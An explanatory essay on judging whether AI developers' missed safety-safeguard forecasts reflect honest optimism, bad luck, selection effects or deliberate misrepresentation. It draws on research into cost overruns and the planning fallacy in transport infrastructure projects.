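# Telling honest optimism from strategic misrepresentation in AI developers' safety forecasts

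## What is a safety forecast, and in what ways can it go wrong?

A safety forecast is a statement by an AI developer that a named safeguard, evaluation or alignment result will be ready by some date or before some event. A safeguard is a measure against harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An alignment result is evidence that a model behaves as its developer intends. Customers, investors and regulators plan around these forecasts. For example, a regulator who expects a safeguard in July may see no need in March to write a rule. When a developer misses the date, they want to know whether it misjudged or misled them. Researchers of public works have already faced this question about railways and bridges that cost more than their planners had forecast.

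In a hypothetical case, a developer announces in January that a safeguard for its most capable model will be ready in 6 months. The work takes 15 months, until April of the following year. The slippage ratio, the time a task took divided by the time first forecast for it, is 15/6, or 2.5. This ratio measures the size of the error but does not show what anyone at the company believed in January.

### Explanations for a late safeguard

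At least six explanations fit the 15 months. Two questions sort them: what did the speaker believe, and on what grounds?

| Explanation | What the speaker believed in January | Grounds for the 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | 6 months was realistic | Sound, but an unlikely setback followed |
| Changed plan | 6 months was realistic for the work as then planned | Sound or not; the developer later moved staff or money elsewhere |
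| Honest optimism | 6 months was realistic | Genuine but incomplete, often a plan with too little room for setbacks |
| Self-deception | 6 months was realistic, a belief that the speaker's own interests had bent | Evidence that the speaker weighed selectively |
| Unsupported forecast | Possibly that 6 months was realistic, possibly not | None that a reasonable person would accept |
| Strategic misrepresentation | 6 months was too early | Often good grounds for a later date, which the speaker kept back |

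Bad luck is hard to rule out as the reason for missed forecasts. If "6 months" meant that the developer had a 50% chance of finishing by then, even a perfect forecaster would miss half of such dates. The chance of missing ten out of ten would be about one in a thousand if the forecasts were independent. But forecasts from one company seldom are, because a single reorganisation or shortage of computing power can delay everything at once. Even a run of misses that ruled out luck would not rule out any of the other explanations in the table.

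A postponed date can mean that a developer changed its plan or that it was failing to meet it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes dated safety goals and a log of revisions to them in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026). On 5 May 2026, the company moved the date for the first phase of a security project from 15 May to 30 September. It explained that it had put the relevant resources into a broader set of security improvements, which it expected to bring a larger safety benefit. If that is the full explanation, the original forecast was never tested. But a company that was already running late could give the same reason, and we can't tell from the log entry alone whether the work would have been ready on 15 May.

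Honest optimism and self-deception are both sincere, but they differ in what produced the belief. Unsupported forecasts overlap with other categories because they are defined only by their lack of grounds. An executive who picks 6 months because a rival has just announced 7 has made an unsupported forecast, however confident the executive feels. The category is useful because grounds tend to leave more evidence than beliefs do, and an outsider can ask to see that evidence, such as a schedule or an engineer's estimate.

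A company's forecast may also pass through several people who believe different things. The engineer on the project may expect it to take 12 months, a manager may cut this to 9, and the executive announcing it may hear only "6 if all goes well" and believe it. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, describe large projects as chains of principals and agents, in which one party acts on another's behalf but has its own interests. Somebody in such a chain can knowingly skew a number and pass it to somebody who repeats it in good faith. Anyone who concludes that "the company" lied, or did not, therefore has to specify who in the chain they mean.

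### Why a release decision can rest on a forecast

Safety forecasts matter most where a developer has made its own conduct depend on whether safeguards are ready. It does so in a safety framework, which sets out how the developer will test its models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do when it finds them. Some frameworks now have legal functions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, serves as the company's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and as a public summary of its safety rules under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A system card is narrower. The developer publishes it with a new model to report how that model performed in tests and which safeguards protect it.

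The basic rule in many frameworks is an if-then commitment. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if it needs time to add them. OpenAI's version concerns residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk is above the acceptable level, the company does not deploy the model unless it adds safeguards that reduce it.

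Read strictly, a rule of this kind depends only on safeguards that already exist. Forecasts matter for planning, because a developer that expects capability X in two years has to staff the work on Y so that it finishes by then. In a passage that Carnegie Endowment quotes, Google DeepMind acknowledges that a model may reach the threshold before the safeguards are ready, and says that it would then pause or put additional protocols in place. If it pauses, the developer itself loses time because its forecast was wrong.

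If a developer may go ahead before a safeguard is finished, other people bear the consequences of a wrong forecast. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of past roadmap entries, contains a rule of this sort for new models that only the company's own staff use. The officer in charge of the safety policy "can (and usually will)" allow temporary use before the alignment audit is complete, as long as the company finishes the audit within a reasonable period. The officer is then relying on a forecast of when the audit will end. If the developer in the invented case had reasoned the same way and released its model publicly in month 3, the public would have gone 12 months without the safeguard instead of the 3 the developer expected.

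### Forecasts, goals, commitments and claims about the present

"The safeguard will be ready in July" can be a forecast, a goal or a commitment, and a missed date should be judged differently in each case. A forecast is wrong when it gives the date a better chance than the evidence supported, and insincere when the speaker privately expected something else. A goal can be sensible even with a one-in-three chance of success, since a demanding date may make people work faster, but it is insincere if nobody intends to pursue it. A commitment is broken if the date is missed, whatever the speaker expected. A claim about the present, such as "the safeguard is running", is true or false when it is made, so later events cannot excuse a false one.

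Developers' documents mix all four. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, roadmap items are "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic says they are meant to act as a "forcing function" that gets departments to prioritise work they might otherwise put off. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic nonetheless accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. On this evidence, a critic who calls a missed roadmap date a broken promise has mistaken a goal for a commitment.

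But the same goals often come with forecasts. In February 2026 Anthropic was "highly confident" that it would complete a report on data retention due on 1 April, and had "moderate confidence" in a method for finding weaknesses in its own filters by the following January. Readers can compare these estimates with the results, but only roughly, since "moderate" could mean 50% or 75%. Anthropic also expects to have accomplished most of its goals by the time its AI systems could automate the work of large research teams, which it considers plausible as soon as early 2027. Such a forecast depends on two uncertain dates, so the safeguards could be ready when the company expected and still be late because the capability came sooner.

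Claims about the present appear beside these forecasts. In the same roadmap, Anthropic says its current assessment and monitoring methods are sufficient to make the case that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models is very low. Its policy also provides for Risk Reports, which cover the company's models together every three to six months. These reports may describe safeguards that are already in place or that the company plans to implement shortly, so a reader has to check which kind a given sentence describes.

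Developers can also move a statement from one category to another. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what competitors did. The current version separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. As a result, a late safeguard that might have breached the old policy might now count as a missed goal.

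### The planning fallacy

Researchers have studied honest optimism longer than the other sincere explanations. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own task will take even when they know that similar tasks ran late. They attributed this error to planners concentrating on the details of the case at hand and neglecting the distribution of outcomes in similar cases.

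Working from the details produces dates that are too early because people don't intuitively grasp how small risks add up. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each setback is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs may be large. With ten independent setbacks at 10% each, it is 65%. People may add a margin for delay, but Kahneman and Tversky observe that it is rarely adequate, because the revised date stays anchored to the original one.

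Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to ask how long such projects usually last instead of what difficulties this one might meet. They called these the external and internal approaches, now known as the outside view and the inside view. The outside view needs a group of comparable cases, and they conceded that some problems hardly have one, such as predicting the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. A new kind of AI safeguard may also have few comparable cases. As a partial solution for cost forecasts, they suggested comparing percentage overruns instead of absolute costs, since projects in quite different technologies can have similarly unrealistic plans. The slippage ratio applies the same idea to time.

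*Daniel Kahneman: Beware the 'inside view'* describes a team Kahneman led in the 1970s to write a textbook on decision making for Israeli schools. After about a year, he asked every member to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls it a fluke that the outside view, the forecast based on similar teams, was so accurate here, and one anecdote proves little anyway. But Fox knew the other teams' history and had still just written down an estimate as optimistic as everyone else's. A forecaster can therefore know discouraging facts without connecting them to the forecast. If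 the team had promised the ministry a draft in two years after hearing Fox's answer, it could no longer have claimed that it hadn't made the connection.

The standard experiment came later, in Buehler, Griffin and Ross's *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They telephoned 37 psychology students in the final semester of an honours thesis course at the University of Waterloo in Canada. They asked each student to predict, as accurately as possible, when they would submit their thesis, and then to give one date assuming everything went as well as it could and another assuming everything went as badly as it could. The course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates, so the result did not depend on the students' memories.

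The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5 days, about 1.6 times as long. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had called most accurate. Their worst-case guesses averaged 48.6 days, and more than half of the students missed those too. These averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later. However, students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times, so a forecaster can be well informed about a task and still err heavily in one direction.

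The students might have named early dates to impress the interviewer, so in a second study Buehler and colleagues told some participants beforehand that the purpose was to check their predictions' accuracy. These participants were just as optimistic as the rest. For academic projects, the students were on average 74% certain of meeting their dates, and 37% met them. In a third study, students thought aloud while predicting. About 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the work and 3% were about possible obstacles, and they rarely mentioned how earlier projects had gone. These studies are good evidence that sincere people can overrun even when they have little to gain from an early date. They cannot show that a company with investors and a product launch made its error in the same way, and the ratio of 1.6 on a student thesis is well below the 2.5 on a safeguard.

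Outsiders are also biased. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict how long another person would take to finish a task, the observers overestimated the time. So if a critic found the January announcement absurd when it was made, that is only weak evidence that the developer secretly agreed.

### Why the explanation matters

Flyvbjerg and colleagues divide forecasting errors into honest mistakes, deception and bad luck. They recommend the outside view to correct honest mistakes, and transparency, accountability and better-aligned incentives to counter deception. Buehler and colleagues' experiments support using the outside view, at least on a small scale. In their fourth study, they instructed students to connect relevant past experiences with their predictions, and the optimistic bias disappeared. If the developer in the invented case sincerely expected to finish in 6 months,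 a record of how long earlier safeguards took could help it set a realistic date next time.

The same record would not improve the forecasts of a developer that expected 15 months and announced 6, because it already has the better estimate. It might even use the method to defend the early date by choosing a flattering set of comparisons. It will change its dates when announcing an early one does it more harm than good. Penalties may do little for the sincere forecaster, since Kahneman and Tversky noted that the planning fallacy frequently occurs even where underestimates are penalized. Self-deception probably calls for both the record and penalties, because the belief is sincere and self-interest sustains it.

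## How did infrastructure researchers conclude that planners were lying?

In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) concluded that promoters and their forecasters had mostly understated costs on purpose, which they called strategic misrepresentation, or lying. They rejected the explanation given in most studies of overruns on public works, which attribute them to poor data, imperfect methods and the difficulty of predicting the future. Their evidence came from 258 transport projects worth about US$90 billion, in 20 countries on five continents. The largest earlier study they knew of had covered 66 projects.

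### How the study measured an overrun

In this study, a project's estimated cost is the construction cost forecast at the time of the decision to build, and its actual cost is the construction cost in the accounts at completion. Both are adjusted for inflation, and the overrun is the difference as a percentage of the estimate. A railway approved at $100 million and finished at $145 million has an overrun of 45%. A project that took 45% longer than forecast would have a slippage ratio of 1.45.

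Some practitioners, including Simon in *Let's Make Forecast and Actual Comparisons Fair*, objected that an estimate made so early is bound to be rough. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors replied that legislators and investors had relied on this estimate when they made their decisions, and that rough estimates should sometimes be too high and sometimes too low.

Comparing results with a later forecast can also hide the error in the original one. Lave (1991), in *Playing the Rail Transit Forecasting Game*, reports that planners in Portland, Oregon, first projected 42,400 daily riders for a new rail line by 1990. Closer to the opening, they predicted 17,000 for the first year. When the line beat that figure by 3,000, its promoters and the local media called it a success, although it carried less than half the number first projected.

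Promoters also objected that projects change. The Los Angeles Blue Line, for instance, gained safer crossings, better sidewalks and new fences after its first estimate, so the final cost was for a different railway from the one first estimated. The authors answered that promoters often leave out safety or environmental costs at first and add them gradually once the project is under way. That answer works for costs the promoters could foresee. But if a city adds fences because residents later ask for them, it has changed its plan, and the study still counts the fences as an overrun.

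The authors looked for every project with usable figures rather than drawing a random sample. They found 343 and dropped 85 whose data were unreliable, incomplete or too old to adjust for inflation. They believe the remaining 258 understate overruns, because managers of the worst projects have reason to withhold their accounts. As evidence, they cite a group of Swedish road projects with figures from the state auditor. Those projects had larger overruns than the roads in the full sample.

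### What the study found

| Project type | Mean overrun | Standard deviation | Projects in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20.4% | 29.9 | 167 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 62.4 | 33 |
| Rail | 44.7% | 38.4 | 58 |
| All | 27.6% | 38.7 | 258 |

Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects, or about 222 of the 258. If underestimates and overestimates had been equally common, the figure would have been about 129. The underestimates were also larger than the overestimates. However, the results varied widely. For bridges and tunnels, the standard deviation, which measures spread around the mean, was nearly twice the mean, so the average overrun doesn't reliably predict the overrun on any particular bridge or tunnel.

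The authors then checked whether estimates had improved. For the 111 projects with a known decision year, they found no significant relation between that year and the size of the overrun. A second test, using the completion year for 246 projects, gave the same result. They concluded that underestimation was about as large as it had been 10, 30 and 70 years earlier. The tests show only that the data contain no clear trend, and they could have missed a modest improvement.

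### The argument by elimination

The inference from these figures to lying goes through several steps:

1. If overruns came from bad data, weak methods or unforeseeable events, estimates would be too high about as often as too low. They are too low 86% of the time.
2. If inexperience or crude methods were to blame, estimates would get better as planners gained experience and better methods. They did not.
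3. Technical error is therefore not the main cause.
4. If planners were sincerely optimistic, they would learn from their overruns and the optimism would fade. The overruns did not shrink.
5. Sincere optimism is therefore not the main cause.
6. Promoters gain from low estimates, which help to win approval and funding, and they seldom pay a penalty for being wrong. Deliberate understatement would produce errors that lean one way and persist for decades, as these do.
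7. Deliberate understatement is therefore the best explanation.

Every step in the argument concerns outcomes, incentives or how people generally behave. Nobody in the study observed what forecasters believed when they wrote down their numbers. The argument therefore depends on whether the list of explanations is complete and whether the author had good grounds for rejecting each alternative.

The authors have fairly strong grounds for ruling out technical error, because a bias this consistent needs a cause that pushes in one direction. Sincere optimism is harder to dismiss. They concede that it "would account for the data" if forecasters had stayed optimistic for 70 years, but they find it incredible that a whole profession would fail to learn. The planning fallacy is a reason to doubt this judgement about human psychology, because it can persist even when people have experienced past delays.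 The authors also write that "optimism" calculated from incentives is simply deception, but incentives can also lead forecasters to deceive themselves.

The body of the article is more cautious than its abstract. The authors wrote that they did not claim "final proof that lying is the main cause", and that the next step would be to ask many forecasters about their intentions. *How Planners Deal with Uncomfortable Knowledge* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) later summarised the finding as underestimation that "appears to be deliberate in many cases". This weaker claim is easier to defend because it allows that many forecasters may have been sincere.

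The Channel Tunnel shows the limits of judging a forecaster's honesty from the outcome of one project. In 1987 Eurotunnel, the company that owned the project, told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. According to the 2002 article, the prospectus gave the best possible outcome, and anyone who took it for the average outcome "was, in effect, deceived". The World Bank had found this practice so common in large projects that it named it the "everything goes according to plan" principle. But the authors add that showing the deception was intentional is quite another matter. The 10% may have been an unsupported forecast that the directors believed.

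### Pickrell's search for innocent causes

Don Pickrell, an economist at the US Department of Transportation, had earlier tried to trace forecasting errors to their sources. *A Desire Named Streetcar* (Pickrell, 1992) compared forecasts with results for new rail systems in eight American cities. Of the seven systems with a forecast of rail passengers, only Washington's carried more than half the forecast number. Baltimore's and Portland's carried somewhat less than half, and those in Miami, Buffalo, Pittsburgh and Sacramento carried less than a third. Atlanta had no separate rail forecast, and its buses and trains together carried 8% more passengers than forecast, but nine years later than planned and helped by the city's growth. Among the cities that had forecast spending, overruns ranged from 17% in Sacramento to more than 150% in Washington.

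A ridership forecast depends on assumptions about population, jobs, fares, train speeds, connecting buses and the cost of driving. If these inputs turn out wrong, an honest planner with a sound model will still miss. To estimate how much of the gap between forecast and actual ridership came from such errors, Pickrell multiplied the error in each input by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in ridership that follows from a 1% change in the input, and added up the results. He picked elasticities from the high end of the plausible range so that the input errors would explain as much of the gap as possible. They explained less than half of it in every case except Buffalo's, where they explained all of it.

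In Miami, for instance, the local population and the number of downtown jobs came out slightly above forecast. The trains ran as often as planned and a little faster, and fares were lower. The one large shortfall was in connecting buses, with only about 40% of the planned number running. Yet the system carried 36,700 riders a day against a forecast of 202,000, according to *Political Aspects of Forecasting* (Wachs, 2009). Martin Wachs, a planning researcher who studied such forecasts for decades, adds that the consulting firm that made the forecast later got the job of forecasting for a Los Angeles subway because of its "track record of success". He thinks success may have meant getting the project built.

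Pickrell also looked for innocent explanations of the cost overruns. Design changes were generally minor. Construction delays mattered more, because they exposed projects to extra years of inflation, and unexpected inflation accounted for more than half of the overrun in four cities. Some of the ridership errors had a technical source. In several cities the modellers had seriously underestimated how much passengers dislike changing from a bus to a train, which could have been an honest mistake. But Pickrell was troubled that virtually every error favoured the most expensive kind of rail project under consideration.

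He also found that better forecasts did not always change decisions. After four local governments in Portland voted unanimously for a light rail line, planners raised its estimated construction cost by 22%, nearly doubled its estimated operating costs and cut its expected ridership by almost a third. None of the four governments publicly discussed whether to reconsider. This suggests that officials had reasons for wanting the line that did not depend on the forecast, though it doesn't show that the first forecast was dishonest.

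Federal grants gave cities a reason to prefer low estimates. Cities competed with one another for the money, and federal taxpayers covered two-thirds or more of the overrun on six of the eight projects. Overruns were comparatively modest where Washington limited its commitment to absorb them, as in Miami and especially Sacramento. Two cities are very weak evidence, though, and a later study, *Trust in forecasts*, found no significant relation between the federal share of the cost and the accuracy of ridership forecasts in 67 American transit projects completed between 1983 and 2012. But all 67 came from the same federal grant programme, so we can't use the comparison to infer what forecasts would have been if cities had not competed for grants at all.

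### What forecasters admitted

To learn what forecasters believed, researchers had to ask them. Wachs interviewed public officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American transit proposals. In case after case, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues summarise his work, they told him that they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors and get projects started. One planner admitted repeatedly lowering a project's cost estimate and raising its passenger forecast because a local elected official wanted it built. Others said they deliberately understated costs to save public money, since a generous budget would encourage contractors to spend it.

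Lave also quotes Wachs on consultants who told him that success in their business required adjusting results to the client's wishes. One defended himself by saying that he was less dishonest than some of his rivals. Wachs also knew of at least five people whom employers had fired and blacklisted for objecting to instructions to "revise" a forecast or for telling newspapers about a distorted one. Employers who do this drive out the people most likely to report an unwelcome number. Those who stay may be willing to lie, or they may be more optimistic.

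In the abstract of an article on the ethics of forecasting, Wachs writes that the public expects a forecast to help it choose between options, but the forecaster's superiors often want support for an option they have already chosen on political grounds. The superiors then present the forecast as unbiased analysis.

Lave explains how a forecaster can do this without using any plainly false numbers. Many parameters in a ridership model have a range of defensible values, and the forecaster can choose the most favourable value for several of them at once. If three independent parameters each have a 10% chance of turning out as well as assumed, the chance that all three do is one in a thousand. A seasoned forecaster called this "compound optimism". A critic who questioned the parameters one by one would find some justification for each.

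Lave also describes planners who believe so strongly in public transport that they slant their own work. Such a planner sees a low ridership forecast, decides that the assumed household incomes must be too high, cuts them by 20% and finds the new result much more reasonable. Lave calls the slanting conscious, but also says these planners have talked themselves into believing that people will use the trains. If they check only the results they dislike, they can sincerely accept a misleading forecast. That is closer to self-deception than to strategic misrepresentation, though the finished forecast would look the same in either case.

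Wachs's interviews covered a small number of cases, and he acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial, but he suspected that the abuse was "nearly universal". In a 2009 presentation, he reported that 33 of the 35 American transit projects he had studied had overestimated ridership and 28 had underestimated costs. If errors were independent and equally likely to fall either way, 28 or more underestimates would occur in about one in 4,000 such samples. Wachs concluded that this could not happen by accident. The count rules out balanced errors, but sincere optimists would also produce a lopsided count, so his case that planners lied rests on the interviews.

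For guidance published in 2004, Flyvbjerg and the Danish consultancy COWI carried out similar interviews in Britain with officials, planners and consultants involved in large transport projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues quote several of them in their 2009 article on delusion and deception. One said that planners often know the real costs ("You know that the budget is too low") but find it difficult to tell politicians and private partners, because everyone knows that high costs reduce the chance of national funding. A project manager said that most decent consultants would reject an obviously bad project, but that many had an incentive to keep a doubtful one going.

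The planner's remark is valuable because it describes someone who knows a more accurate figure and has a reason to withhold it. However, it describes what planners often know and doesn't identify a specific forecast that anyone could check. The politician who announces the budget may also be repeating it in good faith.

The same 2009 article cites a study of the stated causes of inaccurate traffic forecasts on 234 rail and road projects. "Deliberately slanted forecasts" was given as a main cause for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. People have reasons not to admit to slanting a forecast, so the true share may be higher. Taken at face value, though, these answers suggest that deception was a common cause of bad rail forecasts but that most had other causes.

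The Sydney Opera House comes closest to a case where one budget was published and a higher one kept private. The state government announced a budget of 7 million Australian dollars before an election, and the building eventually cost 102 million. Kim Utzon, the architect's son, told Flyvbjerg that the published budget was an eighth of the real one. If a document from the time confirmed this, it would show that somebody had the higher figure while the public got the lower one. Statistics about overruns can't show that. But Kim Utzon had a reason to blame the politicians, because people had blamed his father for the overrun.

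### Two models, and when each applies

In 2002, Flyvbjerg and his co-authors rejected optimism as a primary cause of overruns. By 2009, Flyvbjerg gave it much more weight. Writing with Garbuio and Lovallo, he described delusion and deception as complementary explanations that are often hard to separate in practice.

The delusion model is a psychological explanation in which planners commit the planning fallacy and then adjust too little from their first plan. For example, a RAND Corporation study of 44 chemical plants that used new technology found that they cost, on average, more than twice their initial estimates. Managers kept underestimating the final cost at every later stage, even when they had much more information.

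The deception model concerns principals and the agents who act for them. For a city tunnel, the taxpayers are the principals of the state government, which funds the project. The local government proposes the project on behalf of both, and hires consultants and builders as its agents. In each relationship, the agent tends to know more than the principal and wants something different. The local government wants the state's money, the consultants want another contract, and a builder can bid low, expecting to charge more for changes later. Deception becomes more likely when nobody is accountable for the result, or when the agent will have left before the result is known. Large projects commonly take 10 to 15 years from the start of planning to opening, much longer than an election term of about four years.

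Which model dominates depends, in this account, on how well forecasters can learn and on whether they gain from being accurate:

| | Forecaster gains from accuracy | Forecaster gains from optimism |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, clear feedback | Little bias, as in weather forecasts | Mostly deception, as in release dates for computer games |
| Rare or unclear feedback | Mostly delusion, as with small business owners | Both, with the largest errors, as in rail projects |

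Small business owners bear most of the losses from their own mistakes, yet about a third consider their success certain, while more than 80% of such ventures fail. Computer game companies, by contrast, release many titles and so have plenty of chances to learn how long one takes, but they keep missing the release dates they announce. The authors regard this as a tactic to stop customers from buying a competitor's game. They infer it from the companies' experience and incentives, much as the 2002 study inferred lying from persistent overruns. A studio's internal schedule would be better evidence of whether it believed the date it announced.

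The 2009 article also weakens one step of the earlier argument. It notes that a large project is often a once-in-a-career decision for the executive in charge, who therefore has little chance to learn from past mistakes. If so, decades of unchanged overruns are more compatible with sincerity than the 2002 article assumed. The point applies less to consultants and professional forecasters, who may work on many projects.

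The paper's main public-sector test of the two models compares rail and road projects. Rail overruns are about twice as large, and rail promoters typically compete for discretionary grants, while road agencies receive block funding. Wachs notes that American forecasters use the same forecasting techniques for both, so technique is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap fits the deception model, but the delusion model predicts it too, because planners build more roads than railways and have more opportunity to learn from road projects.

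Changes in transit forecasts over time provide evidence that doesn't depend on comparing transit with roads. Voulgaris (2017) found that American transit forecasts were becoming more accurate and less biased. Over the same period, people in the field had come to see forecasts less as a way to promote projects and more as a way to inform local decisions. Forecasts should improve in roughly this way if incentives had been distorting them. However, part of the improvement in cost estimates came from cities choosing more modest projects, which are probably easier to forecast whatever the forecaster's motives.

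## Could honest forecasters have made the same errors?

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved that when people choose projects partly on the basis of uncertain cost estimates, the projects they pick will cost more than forecast on average, even if the estimates for all the candidates together are unbiased. Economists call a similar selection effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much. The case that planners lied assumes that honest estimates would be too high about as often as too low, but because of this selection effect, that need not be true of the projects that were chosen.

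### How choosing an estimate creates a bias

Suppose a developer has two plans for a safeguard, and either would take 24 months. The engineers' estimate for each plan is equally likely to be 18 or 30 months, independently of the other, so their estimates are right on average. The developer picks the plan with the shorter estimate and announces it.

Both estimates come out at 30 months a quarter of the time. Otherwise at least one is 18, and the developer announces 18. The announced estimate therefore averages 0.75 × 18 + 0.25 × 30 = 21 months, and the work runs 3 months late on average. The developer misses three-quarters of its dates, although every engineer gave an honest estimate. With more plans to choose from, the bias grows:

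| Plans to choose from | Average announced estimate | Average delay | Share of dates missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 0 months | 50% |
| 2 | 21 months | 3 months | 75% |
| 3 | 19.5 months | 4.5 months | 88% |
| 5 | 18.4 months | 5.6 months | 97% |

With three plans, the share of missed dates is close to the 86% of projects that went over budget in the 2002 study by Flyvbjerg and his co-authors. The numbers here are invented, so the match is a coincidence, but honest errors can produce a count that lopsided.

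In Eliasson and Fosgerau's general model, each project has a true payoff X and a forecast payoff Y. Forecasts are right on average across all candidate projects, so E(Y − X) = 0, where E is the average. A higher forecast makes approval more likely, though other factors can also affect the decision. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that E(Y − X) is then above zero among the approved projects, so these projects disappoint on average.

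They also prove that the bias grows as approval becomes harder to win. This weakens the argument that overruns under fierce competition for money are evidence of deliberate understatement. Such competition gives promoters a reason to understate costs, but it would also increase overruns if every promoter were honest, because only the projects with the most favourable-looking estimates would be funded.

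Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated the effect using 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's investment plan for 2010–2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects that then had the highest ratio of benefits to costs. Errors with a standard deviation of 30% produced average overruns of about 15%, and a standard deviation of 50% produced about 30%. Average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from 0% to 50%, so selection alone could account for much of what researchers had observed. The simulation can't show that it did, because Eliasson and Fosgerau had to assume the size of the errors. Nobody knows what the rejected projects would have cost. They write that they refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception.

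One objection is that officials often ignore forecasts, so there would be no selection effect. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that money is scarce, so predicted costs almost always influence the choice, and that planners drop many ideas before anyone publishes an estimate. If officials did ignore forecasts, the deception theory would also be weaker, since promoters gain little by understating a cost that nobody considers.

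Selection can be told apart from deception in at least two ways. Selection operates only when somebody makes a choice, so once the developer has committed to a plan, fresh and unbiased estimates of the remaining work should err in both directions. A series of revised dates that all prove too early needs another explanation. Selection also can't produce a delay larger than the largest error among the original estimates. If no engineer thought a safeguard would take less than 12 months, choosing among their estimates can't explain an announced forecast of 6 months.

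The most useful evidence would come from the estimates for plans that were not chosen. In the two-plan example, these estimates average 27 months, and a developer that carried out the rejected plan anyway would finish 3 months early on average. Rejected railways never get built, so their estimates can't be tested, but AI developers may well finish safeguards whose dates they never announced. A company working on ten safeguards might publish dates only for those its engineers expect to finish soon. If selection were the whole explanation, the announced safeguards would tend to run late and the others early, and the ten estimates together would be about right. If the company had instead shortened its estimates before announcing them, its private estimates for those safeguards would be later than the public ones.

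Eliasson and Fosgerau also derive a test that needs only completed projects. If forecast errors add to the true payoff, the projects that turn out best should have the smallest overestimates. But deception could also produce this pattern, because promoters of weak projects have to exaggerate more to get them approved.

Selection is a better excuse for early misses than for later ones. A developer whose announced dates have slipped by an average of 3 months can add 3 months to the next one. If it knows its record and still announces the uncorrected date, the forecast is at best unsupported.

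### The most likely date and the average date

Honest errors can also be lopsided without any selection. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) tracked 292 investments through Sweden's national plans from 2010 to 2022. Between a project's first appearance in a plan and its readiness for construction, the estimated cost rose by almost 60% on average. However, the estimate rose by 20% or less for half of the projects, and the most common change was close to zero. A minority of projects with very large increases pulled up the average. Eliasson suggests that early estimates reflect a project's most likely cost, which is lower than the average cost when a few projects go badly wrong.

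The same thing can happen with dates. Suppose a safeguard has a 40% chance of taking 6 months, a 30% chance of taking 9 and a 30% chance of taking 15. The most likely duration is 6 months, but the average is 9.6, and a developer that announces 6 months will miss the date 60% of the time. An engineer who takes "When will it be ready?" to mean the most likely date can sincerely answer "in 6 months".

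To tell an honest forecast from a deceptive one, we need to know what the forecaster meant by the number and how they expected the audience to take it. Suppose a developer forecasts that a project will take 6 months because that is the single most likely outcome. An engineer who privately puts the chance of success within 6 months at 40%, and says so when asked, has been unclear at worst. An executive who knows that figure and tells a regulator to count on the date has misled the regulator, even though 6 months is the most likely outcome.

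### The dispute over baselines and changes of scope

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) attacked the 2002 study's methods in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* and likened its conclusions to fake news. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in the same journal with *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, in a similarly heated tone. Much of the dispute is about statistics and manners, but some of it is about whether the planners were honest.

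Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui objected to the estimate that the study compared with the final cost. They preferred the budget at the time of contracting, which is set after the decision to build and usually makes overruns look smaller. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that the contract budget is the right baseline for judging builders, but not for judging whether the decision to build was well informed.

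The choice of baseline estimate can change the measured overrun enormously. For 276 Swedish projects finished between 2004 and 2022, Eliasson found that the final cost exceeded the estimate at the government's go-ahead by only 4% on average, with a median of 1%. Nearly all the growth had come earlier. The government could formally have cancelled the projects as their estimates rose, but it rarely does so once a project has entered the national plan. It had often, in effect, committed itself based on the early, much less accurate estimates.

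These accurate late estimates are some evidence that Sweden's Transport Administration was not trying to deceive. Eliasson adds that the agency had little reason to, because its budget doesn't depend on the estimates for individual projects, though local promoters did have a reason to understate costs at the start. But a planner who lied only until the project was safe from cancellation would also produce low early estimates and accurate late ones.

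Projects can still run over budget when costs are measured from a later baseline. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that Love's own study of 58 Australian transport projects measured costs from contracting, and 55 of the projects went over budget. They also show how missing data can make a record look better than it was. Researchers at the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, had found that most projects came in close to their announced costs, but they had assumed no early overrun for the 68% of projects without early cost data. Anyone checking whether AI developers met their dates would make the same mistake by counting every undocumented result as on time.

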